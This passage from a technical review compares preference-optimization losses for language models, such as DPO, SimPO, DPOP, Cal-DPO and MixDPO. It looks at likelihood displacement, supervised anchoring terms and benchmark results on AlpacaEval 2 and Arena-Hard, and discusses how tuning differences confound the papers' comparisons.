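| | Llama 8B | 60.3 | 42.0 | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| | Llama 70B | 67.8 | 41.3 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard (56.7) | ArmoRM | 67.1 | 62.9 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| | Llama 8B | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| | Llama 70B | 71.8 | 65.4 | 70.8 | 71.1 |

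DPOP scored below DPO in all twelve rows, and with ArmoRM's pairs it barely changed Llama's score from its starting point. SimPO+NLL scored below SimPO in nine rows, in one of them by only 0.2 points. For Mistral with ArmoRM, the comparison is less controlled than the others because the DPO and SimPO scores come from models that other people trained and published.

One of SimPO+NLL's three wins is a near-tie. The other two are large, and both come from Llama with pairs ranked by the 8B judge, where SimPO+NLL scored 82.9 on AlpacaEval 2, against 66.8 for SimPO and 72.9 for DPO. These two wins are weaker evidence for an anchor than their size suggests, because SimPO's score varied so much with the judge. It rose by 18.6 points when the 70B judge replaced the 8B one, while DPO's barely changed. Yet the two sets of pairs were of similar quality by the measure Chen and colleagues used, agreement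 with Mixtral, which was 79.5% for the 8B judge's choices and 82.3% for the 70B judge's.

Nobody has explained this exception. SimPO may be sensitive to wrongly ranked pairs, and the supervised term may protect it. The Mistral result is evidence against a general protective effect, since SimPO+NLL trailed SimPO there by ten points on AlpacaEval 2 with pairs from the same judge. The SimPO runs on the 8B judge's pairs may also just have turned out badly. The search covered three times as many settings for SimPO+NLL as for SimPO, which gave SimPO+NLL more chances of a good run.

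### How far should the likelihood fall?

Chen and colleagues also plotted the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of many checkpoints against the log-likelihood of the chosen responses. As the likelihood fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that a small drop in likelihood helps and that a large one indicates overfitting to the preference data.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar curve in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO and two related losses, then used a reward model to compare the answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 433 prompts. At both sizes, a curve with one bend fitted the relation between chosen likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Neither the highest likelihoods nor the widest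 gaps between chosen and rejected responses produced the best answers. Under DPO, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps.

Shi and colleagues think that a slightly lower likelihood makes the model's output more varied, which helps it with new prompts. They offer two signs that the likelihood has fallen too far. The first is a drop in the entropy (a measure of spread) of the ten most likely next tokens. This entropy rises at first, as other tokens become nearly as likely as those of the chosen response. A later drop means the other tokens have become more likely. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes sampling more random and can lead to answers that switch language midway.

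Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts in their experiments. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in other recent work, where preventing likelihood displacement improved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but lowered them on WildBench, a set of open-ended tasks.

Neither curve isolates the effect of likelihood, because the chosen likelihood falls as training goes on. A checkpoint with a small fall has often trained for less time or at a lower learning rate, so the rise and decline in the curves could come from training too little and then too much. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the chosen likelihood from falling while training continues.

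### A permitted budget

Chen and colleagues did this with a loss that tolerates a set amount of decline, which they call budget-controlled regularization:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\delta\right).$$

The penalty applies only when the chosen response's log-probability falls by more than $\delta$. The experiments use $\lambda=1$ and values of $\delta$ from 1 to 8. Even a drop of 8 is small for a long answer. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by less than three percent. Once the drop exceeds $\delta$, the penalty pushes the log-probability back up with a weight of 1, while the DPO term's weight never exceeds $\beta$, which is at most 0.1 here, so $\delta$ is close to a hard limit on the drop.

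The SimPO version has no reference model, so it penalizes the chosen response when its average negative log-likelihood per token exceeds $\delta$. Because $\delta$ is an absolute threshold, the penalty can apply to a response that was unlikely from the start, before training has made it any less likely.

Chen and colleagues tested the budget only on pairs from the 70B judge.

| | DPO | DPO with budget | SimPO | SimPO with budget |
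|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 80.5 | 79.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 63.1 |

The budget made almost no difference to DPO's quality, so DPO did not need a large fall in the chosen likelihood to reach its usual win rate. The effects on SimPO were less even. With Mistral, it gained four points on one benchmark and lost almost eight on the other. The gain on Llama from 85.3 to 85.9 is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points per score.

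The likelihood did change on Llama. The average negative log-likelihood per token of the chosen responses was 2.47 for the best plain SimPO model and 2.03 with the budget, which correspond to probabilities of about 8.5% and 13% for a typical token. Both probabilities are very low for text that the starting model had written itself, so the best SimPO models had lost much more likelihood than the "slight" amount that Chen and colleagues recommend. At equal likelihood, models with a budget tended to score higher than those without, so likelihood alone does not determine quality.

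The gap between DPOP (54.2) and DPO with a budget (74.4) may not be due only to allowing a small fall, because the two losses also differ in the strength of the penalty and in whether it sits inside or outside the sigmoid. A run of the new loss with $\delta=0$ would isolate the effect of the allowance, but the search did not include one.

### Two other ways to limit displacement

Two methods from 2026 limit displacement without a separate push on the chosen response, much as BDPO does. SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, changes the implicit reward. With $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it replaces DPO's $\beta\log t$ by

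$$r(y)=\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}.$$

With $\beta=0.01$, as in the paper's experiments, a rejected response that has fallen to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of its reference probability has an implicit reward of −0.05 under DPO and −7.4 under SquaredPO. A modest fall in the rejected response's probability is therefore enough to bring the SquaredPO loss close to zero, after which the loss barely pushes the model further. The reward drops just as steeply when a chosen response loses probability, so the loss discourages that. When a chosen response gains probability, its reward rises only until the response is $e$ times as likely as under the reference model, and then declines.

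The paper compared SquaredPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those of the starting model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

After one epoch, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2 for SquaredPO and 29.6 for DPO, and the MT-Bench scores were practically identical. SquaredPO was clearly safer when training ran too long. However, its win rate of 51% against the starting model means that it improved the summaries very little, if at all, and DPO's best result was hardly better. Because neither method learned much, the summarization experiment cannot show whether resistance to displacement reduces learning. The settings were standard for DPO, and nobody tuned them for SquaredPO.

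Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep the two responses' combined probability steady instead. They add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If the chosen response starts at 0.6 and the rejected one at 0.5, and the rejected one falls to 0.4, the penalty is zero only if the chosen one rises to 0.7. The idea is that whatever the rejected response loses should go to the chosen one and not to responses outside the pair. The DPO version, N-DPO, also divides the log-ratios by length. N-SimPO needs only the penalty.

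The penalty is weak at the strengths used in the experiments. The N-DPO runs on Mistral used $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. At these settings, a 20% fall in the combined probability adds about 0.02 to the upward push on each response, while the preference term's push starts at 0.5.

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch and included DPO+NLL and DPOP as baselines. The table gives reward accuracy on UltraFeedback, then the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

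| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – / 18.2 | – / 18.8 | – / 4.5 |
| DPO | 80.7 / 23.7 | 74.7 / 21.7 | 71.1 / 9.0 |
| N-DPO | about 84 / 25.5 | 77.2 / 25.0 | 73.3 / 9.9 |
| SimPO | 82.1 / 26.3 | 76.2 / 26.7 | 60.2 / 5.2 |
| N-SimPO | 82.1 / 26.1 | 75.8 / 25.5 | 65.1 / 8.7 |
| DPO+NLL | 53.2 / 20.1 | 37.7 / 4.1 | 59.1 / 2.7 |
| DPOP | 72.7 / 18.2 | 61.9 / 15.9 | 67.0 / 4.4 |

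(The paper's main table gives N-DPO a reward accuracy of 94.28 on Mistral. This is also the model's score on an older version of AlpacaEval and is probably a copying error. The figure here comes from the appendix.)

N-DPO beat DPO on all three models, but not all of the gain comes from the penalty. When Im and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the division by length, the win rate fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-SimPO was slightly worse than SimPO on two models and much better on OLMo, where SimPO had barely worked.

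On Llama, the chosen responses kept about the same likelihood throughout N-DPO training, and reward accuracy was higher than DPO's. This run is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that the fall in likelihood is necessary for a high margin and accuracy. But the penalty did not prevent displacement on Mistral and OLMo, where the average token lost more log-probability under N-DPO than under DPO, perhaps because N-DPO trained at three times the learning rate.

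Im and colleagues also found that, on Llama, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in a response's likelihood. This may be why DPO improves what a model writes while making the chosen responses much less likely.

The older anchors did badly here too. DPOP left AlpacaEval 2 at or below the starting score on all three models. It raised the average of seven knowledge and common-sense benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas DPO lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3, so the anchored models retained more knowledge but learned less from the preferences. The DPO+NLL result on Llama is not a fair measure of the method, because its reward accuracy of 37.7% is worse than guessing, and the appendix reports a score of 93.5 on the older AlpacaEval for the same method and model,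 compared with 76.4 in the main table. The paper gives hyperparameter search ranges for DPO, SimPO and its own two methods, but none for the anchored baselines.

### Is a smaller margin a harm in itself?

A smaller margin does not seem harmful by itself. The size of a margin depends on $\beta$ and on the form of the reward, so SquaredPO can produce a large margin with a small change in the model. Plain DPO can produce one by only lowering the probability of the rejected response. Neither margin is a good guide to the text the model generates.

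The best evidence comes from Im and colleagues, who measured N-DPO at three penalty strengths. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.1 shrank the margin by 8 to 11 percent on the three models. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, changed by at most 1.3 points and rose slightly on OLMo.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) makes the stronger claim that a larger margin can go with worse reasoning. He trained three 7B models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ and tested them with short probes that check whether the model gives a correct answer a higher average log-probability than a wrong one. The correlation between the margin and the logic-probe score was −0.91 on LLaMA-2-7B but +0.27 on Mistral-7B. *Capability Traps in DPO*, apparently a later version of the study, likewise reports a sharp decline in logic for only one of its three models.

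The correlation of −0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on only three logic probes, which LLaMA-2 failed on average at every $\beta$. Pollanen describes its logic scores as flat, so the correlation reflects small changes in a score that was always poor. The bigger problem is that $\beta$ is part of the margin. On Mistral the margin was 7.3 at $\beta=0.008$ and 8.3 at $\beta=0.1$. If these are ordinary implicit-reward margins, dividing by $\beta$ gives log-ratio gaps of about 910 and 83, so the run with the larger margin had separated the responses far less. A sweep over $\beta$ therefore cannot show what a larger margin does when $\beta$ is fixed. It does support Pollanen's practical advice not to choose between such runs by their margins.

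Lower reward accuracy is a more serious drawback, because it means the model ranks more pairs in the wrong order. Im and colleagues found that DPO+NLL and DPOP had lower reward accuracy and lower win rates than plain DPO on every model. Chen and colleagues also found both to be lower with DPOP. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good answers, but an anchor that lowers it substantially is probably too strong for the data.

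## Do anchored variants beat plain DPO and SimPO on chat benchmarks?

Anchored variants mostly do not beat plain DPO and SimPO on chat benchmarks. In tests by Meng and colleagues, plain DPO beat every method with a supervised term on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. It also beat DPO+NLL, DPOP and Cal-DPO when another group ran all three on the same data. Anchored methods did better mainly in the Cal-DPO paper's results and on Arena-Hard with one Mistral model. But few of these comparisons changed only the anchor, and nearly all come from papers that promote some other method.

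### The SimPO comparison of 2024

When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO, they compared it with eight other losses in four setups, the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Four of the eight losses contain a supervised term: CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF. SLiC-HF stops pushing the two responses apart once the chosen one leads by a set amount of log-likelihood, and RRHF ranks responses by their average log-likelihood per token. They searched four learning rates for every method and tuned each method's own settings, because they suspected that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little.

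Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 5.8 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 12.3 / 11.6 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
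| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.1 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 26.2 |
| RRHF | 11.6 / 6.9 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 10.8 / 6.6 | 31.3 / 26.5 |

(The paper's main table and its appendix disagree on some scores for CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF in the two Base setups, apparently because rows got swapped. The figures here are the appendix's, which come with answer lengths and error ranges. Either version leaves all three methods behind DPO.)

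On AlpacaEval 2, none of the 16 runs with a supervised term reached DPO's score, let alone SimPO's. ORPO came within half a point of DPO on Mistral-Base. On Llama-3-Instruct, the runs with a supervised term scored 9 to 13 points below DPO.

The supervised term may not explain all of these results, because most alternatives to DPO did worse than DPO in these tests, whether or not they were anchored. Meng and colleagues also tested IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO, which learns from single responses instead of pairs. Neither has a supervised term, and both trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups.

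The Arena-Hard results were different for Mistral-Instruct, where all four methods with a supervised term beat DPO, and CPO scored highest overall. CPO's lead over SimPO is within sampling error, but its lead over DPO is not. Meng and colleagues note that CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's and suggest that this may have raised its score, since Arena-Hard has no length correction. That may well be true of CPO, but it doesn't explain ORPO's result. ORPO's Arena-Hard answers were only 2% longer than DPO's, and it still beat DPO by 4.5 points. Supervised terms therefore had one real success in this table, though it did not recur with the other three starting models.

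Another problem is that none of the four methods is DPO with an anchor added. None uses a reference model, and CPO also lacks SimPO's length normalization. One of the paper's ablations, SimPO without length normalization, helps separate these differences. Apart from the target margin, its loss is nearly the same as CPO's without the supervised term. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 11.9 with Mistral-Base, compared with 9.8 for CPO, and 19.1 with Mistral-Instruct, compared with 23.8 for CPO. By this rough comparison, the supervised term lowered CPO's score by about two points with Mistral-Base and raised it by almost five with Mistral-Instruct. Much of the gap between CPO and SimPO would then come from CPO's lack of length normalization.

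The supervised term in CPO was also very strong. Meng and colleagues fixed its weight at 1, as in the original translation work, and tried values of $\beta$ up to 0.1. With the loss as written, the contrast between the two responses pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of at most 0.1, a tenth of the supervised term's weight. The CPO rows therefore show how a heavily anchored loss performs, and a lighter anchor might have done better.

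### Adding a supervised term and changing nothing else

Two experiments come closer to isolating the anchor's effect. In the first, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct comparison with a better ranker, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. CPO rose to 34.1 and ORPO to 38.1, so the cleaner pairs did little to close their gap with DPO and SimPO. When they then added a supervised term to SimPO, its length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4, well below plain DPO on the same data, and its raw win rate fell from 47.5 to 36.5.

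Twelve points is a large loss, but it is hard to know how strong an anchor caused it, because they give no weight for the term. Their formula does not divide it by length. These runs used $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, so if both responses start with the same average log-probability, SimPO pushes up the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response with a weight of

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\sigma(\gamma)=\frac{10}{200}\times 0.95\approx 0.05.$$

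A supervised weight of 0.05 would match this, and a weight of 1 would be 20 times as strong. Chen and colleagues did divide the term by length and also found that it usually hurt SimPO, so the direction of the effect does not seem to depend on length normalization.

In the second experiment, *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata, Das et al.) sorted the changes that various papers had made to DPO into seven components, including the supervised term, and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The pairs came from the model's own answers, ranked by ArmoRM, and training ran for three epochs. Two models judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, and the table gives the length-controlled win rates.

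| | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | 57.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 44.3 | 61.4 |
| The same plus a supervised term | 39.9 | 60.4 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, adding the supervised term to length-normalized DPO lowered the score by 4.4 points, the largest drop from any added component. The standard error of these scores is under one point. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the drop was only one point, and the raw win rate did not change. According to *RainbowPO*, the two judges agree with human raters about equally often, 68.5% and 67.5% of the time, so there is no good reason to believe only the larger figure. The term probably did some harm here, but how much is uncertain.

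The test also covers less than the paper's summary suggests. *RainbowPO* added the supervised term only to length-normalized DPO, not to plain DPO, and some other components affected the two differently. For instance, choosing pairs by rejection sampling slightly improved plain DPO but made the length-normalized version worse. The hyperparameter table lists only one supervised weight, 0.1. With $\beta=10$ and a 200-token response, length-normalized DPO initially raises the chosen response's likelihood with a weight of 0.025, so the supervised term is about four times as strong. If the code had divided this term by length, it would have been almost too weak to matter, and a drop of 4.4 points would be surprising.

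*RainbowPO* also compared whole methods after one epoch. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the length-controlled scores were 48.0 for SimPO, 38.0 for DPO, 31.9 for CPO and 22.9 for ORPO. The model also scored 22.9 before training, so ORPO produced no measurable improvement. Meng and colleagues found the same ranking with ArmoRM's pairs, except that ORPO scored higher than CPO.

### DPO+NLL, DPOP and Cal-DPO side by side

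The comparisons so far leave out the three anchors designed for DPO itself. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested all three on Llama-3-8B in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They started from the same supervised model as the Llama-3-Base setup above and trained on the existing UltraFeedback pairs, so the data were off-policy. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge to save money.

The comparison also included a remedy for likelihood displacement that removes training pairs instead of changing the loss. It drops pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, as measured by a score that Razin and colleagues devised. One run kept half of the pairs and another kept 90%.

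| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| DPOP | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DPO, half of the pairs kept | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| DPO, 90% of the pairs kept | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |

The three anchored losses scored about half as much as plain DPO. Their scores were barely above the starting model's with length control and below it without length control. Removing similar pairs also lowered scores, and removing more of them lowered scores further. None of these five runs beat DPO, which suggests that likelihood displacement was not a major cause of poor chat answers in this setup.

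How much this counts against the anchors depends on how Pang and colleagues ran them. They give no learning rate, $\beta$ or anchor strength for any of the three, and their only comment on Cal-DPO is that they applied its loss directly. DPO had an advantage because they used a model that Meng and colleagues had tuned and published.

The missing settings could matter a lot. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 that they used for their own method, a supervised term with $\alpha=1$ would start out 200 times as strong as DPO's push on the chosen response, unless they divided it by length. At that strength, the model would do little but imitate the chosen responses. Pang and colleagues also tried pure imitation, training only on the chosen responses, and Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7 to 0.3. A very strong supervised term could therefore explain the poor result for DPO+NLL, but not the one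 for DPOP, which has no such term.

SimPO also ranks below DPO in this table, which is surprising because these are the same two models that Meng and colleagues published, and they reported SimPO ahead. The newer judge may explain the difference. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, *LSC-DPO* (2026) found SimPO ahead of DPO on one version of Arena-Hard and slightly behind on the next.

### Supervised loss on close pairs only

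MixDPO, the method that Pang and colleagues propose, has the best score in that table. They observe that DPO learns more from clear-cut pairs than from close ones, so MixDPO sorts the pairs from easy to hard by the difference between the two responses' UltraFeedback ratings. It trains on the easy pairs with ordinary DPO. For the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, roughly a tenth of the data, it drops the rejected response and trains on the chosen one with supervised loss.

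MixDPO is an unusual anchor because it applies either the DPO loss or the supervised loss to each pair, whereas DPO+NLL applies both to every pair. The DPO phase comes first, and during it nothing keeps the likelihood of an easy pair's chosen response from falling. Pang and colleagues report that sorting the pairs alone improved DPO, and that finishing with supervised training gave a better length-controlled win rate than discarding the close pairs.

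MixDPO also led on AlpacaEval 2 with other starting models. On Mistral-7B, its length-controlled win rate was 7.7%, against 5.1% for DPO and 4.3% for SimPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 29.5%, against 19.5% for DPO and 24.7% for SimPO. But on Arena-Hard, MixDPO trailed both methods with Llama-3-8B, winning 16.6% of comparisons, against 20.4% for DPO and 20.2% for SimPO.

The headline score of 14.4 warrants caution, partly because it depends heavily on which pairs get the supervised loss. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about 18,700 pairs received it, the score fell to 6.5. With about 30,700 pairs, it fell to 3.8, the level of the starting model. When they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth to imitate noisy ratings, the score dropped to 8.7, slightly below plain DPO. The ratings in those two tenths should not differ much, so such a large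 drop suggests either that the method is fragile or that scores vary a lot between training runs. The threshold results also come from AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the chosen threshold may be partly fitted to that benchmark.

MixDPO's raw win rate of 36.7% doesn't match its reported standard error. Over 805 questions, the standard error should be about 1.7 points, but Pang and colleagues report 0.92, which fits a win rate of about 7%. Their standard errors for DPO, SimPO and most of the other methods do match the win rates, so either MixDPO's win rate or its standard error is probably wrong.

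Still, the threshold results fit those of other experiments on heavy anchoring. Adding a little supervised loss on pairs with almost no preference information may do no harm, since those pairs have little contrast to lose, but applying it to half of the dataset removed all of DPO's gain.

### What the inventors found

Xiao and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about their own method. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, on two human preference datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and one of helpful and harmless dialogue. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's output with the starting model's output and with the chosen response in the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won.

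| | Summaries, against start | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against start | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| DPO+NLL | 69.4 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 55.3 |
| DPOP | 73.0 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 57.9 |
| CPO | 73.1 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 64.6 |

Cal-DPO had the highest score in every column, beating DPO by 2 to 5 points and CPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores, so the narrower leads may be due to chance. Of the other anchored variants, DPO+NLL scored below plain DPO in every column, DPOP scored above it on summaries but below it on dialogue, and CPO scored above it in every column despite its very poor results on AlpacaEval 2.

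Xiao and colleagues tested Cal-DPO on general benchmarks using their Zephyr model, trained on UltraFeedback. The largest gain was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Cal-DPO scored 21.7, compared with 13.3 for CPO, 10.5 for DPO and 3.2 for the starting model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Cal-DPO scored 63.2 and DPO 61.3. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the two scored almost the same. Cal-DPO also scored higher than DPO in a chart of AlpacaEval 2 results, with and without length control. None of these comparisons include SimPO.

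Pal and colleagues, who invented DPOP, also reported that it beat DPO on MT-Bench. Their best-known result is Smaug-72B, a DPOP-trained model that in early 2024 became the first open model to average more than 80% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard combined six tests of knowledge, common sense and grade-school mathematics but did not test open-ended chat, so a high rank is weak evidence of chat quality.

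DPO-Positive shares the abbreviation DPOP with a different method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). That method beat DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, but those results are not evidence for DPO-Positive.

### Why inventors and rivals disagree

Cal-DPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in one paper but scores half as much in another. The results could differ this way even if neither paper contains a mistake.

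Part of the explanation is how much each method was tuned. Xiao and colleagues searched five values of $\beta$ for Cal-DPO, from 0.001 to 0.1, and found that large values worked poorly. Because $\beta$ sets Cal-DPO's targets, using a $\beta$ borrowed from DPO means testing a quite different loss. Pang and colleagues do not report the $\beta$ they used for Cal-DPO, but they tried several learning rates and three thresholds for MixDPO.

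Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, following Meng and colleagues. But their ARC and GSM8K scores for the starting model, DPO, SLiC, IPO and CPO match those that Meng and colleagues had published for Mistral-Base to the second decimal, so they probably reused those models or scores. There is nothing improper in that, but it means that Cal-DPO and its competitors were trained differently. Cal-DPO used the RMSprop optimizer with a learning rate of 5e-6, while Meng and colleagues used Adam with learning rates of at most 1e-6. Some of Cal-DPO's advantage on those benchmarks could come from these differences. The table published by Meng and colleagues also includes SimPO, whose ARC score of 62.6 is within a point of Cal-DPO's.

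The tests also measure different things. Half of the scores in the Pythia experiments come from comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, and all of them are for the kind of text the model was trained on. AlpacaEval 2 uses new questions and compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Staying close to the chosen responses is plausibly more useful in the Pythia experiments, but that can't fully explain the results, because DPO+NLL also stays close to them and did worse than DPO in both tests.

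One way to avoid the conflict of interest is to compare only the methods that each paper did not propose. Xiao and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Im and colleagues had no stake in whether DPO beat DPO+NLL, and all three groups found plain DPO ahead in every chat comparison of the two. In comparisons by outsiders, DPOP beat DPO only on the Reddit summaries and lost the rest. CPO's results are more mixed, with clear wins on both Pythia tasks and clear losses on AlpacaEval 2. The only outside comparison for Cal-DPO, on Llama-3-8B, is poorly documented.

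This method can still favor DPO. DPO is the standard baseline, and researchers know how to tune it or can download a well-tuned model, while an unfamiliar anchored loss may get one run with default settings. For DPOP, at least, poor tuning is unlikely to be the main reason it did worse, since it also trailed DPO throughout the carefully tuned comparison by Chen and colleagues.

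## Does a supervised term make the model imitate text written by others?

A strong supervised term probably does make a model imitate whoever wrote its chosen responses, but the evidence is indirect. Supervised training on weaker models' answers can badly damage a good chat model, while the same training on very good answers works almost as well as DPO. In one fairly controlled comparison, a light supervised term slightly improved on plain DPO, even though other models had written the chosen responses.

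### What the term pulls toward

Over a dataset, the supervised term is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the chosen responses. With off-policy data, the term therefore trains the model to reproduce another author's wording, formatting and mistakes, and does not reward it for writing better than that author.

Plain DPO has a different target. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive it for chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

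$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so DPO greatly exaggerates any difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they contain a bulleted list. Lists appear in 60% of chosen responses, 40% of rejected ones and half of the reference model's answers. Training each loss to its minimum with $\beta=0.1$ gives these results:

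| Loss | Answers with a list |
|---|---|
| Supervised loss alone | 60% |
| DPO | over 99.9% |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=0.01$ | 99% |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=0.1$ | 69% |
| DPO+NLL, $\alpha=1$ | 61% |
| DPOP, $\lambda=5$ | 50% |

At $\alpha=1$ the model mostly copies the chosen authors' rate of using lists. DPOP keeps the model at its starting rate because the penalty resists a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses both with and without lists. It therefore ties the model to its own earlier behavior rather than to another author's. The best rate depends on the feature. If lists are useful only some of the time, a rate of 61% may be much better than 99.9%.

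DPO can also turn into imitation. Pan and colleagues consider a setup with fixed chosen responses in which the current model keeps generating the rejected ones. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right),$$

which is the gradient of supervised training with a mild pull toward the reference model. As long as the implicit rewards are small, DPO pushes down all rejected responses with nearly equal weight. When these are random samples from the model itself, the pushes cancel on average, leaving only the upward push on the chosen text.

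### The theoretical case for the term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that staying close to the chosen responses protects the model from learning to favor bad responses unlike any in the preference data. Training may favor such a response because the data give little evidence of how good it is.

Their example has three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only training pair prefers *a* to *b*. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once *b* has probability zero, even if half of the probability goes to *c*, the worst answer. Adding a supervised term for *a* leaves only one solution, in which the model always answers *a*. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove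 more generally that a DPO solution remains optimal however it distributes probability among responses outside the data.

Liu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a pessimistic objective. They look for the policy (the model's distribution over responses) that does best against an adversarially chosen reward function:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

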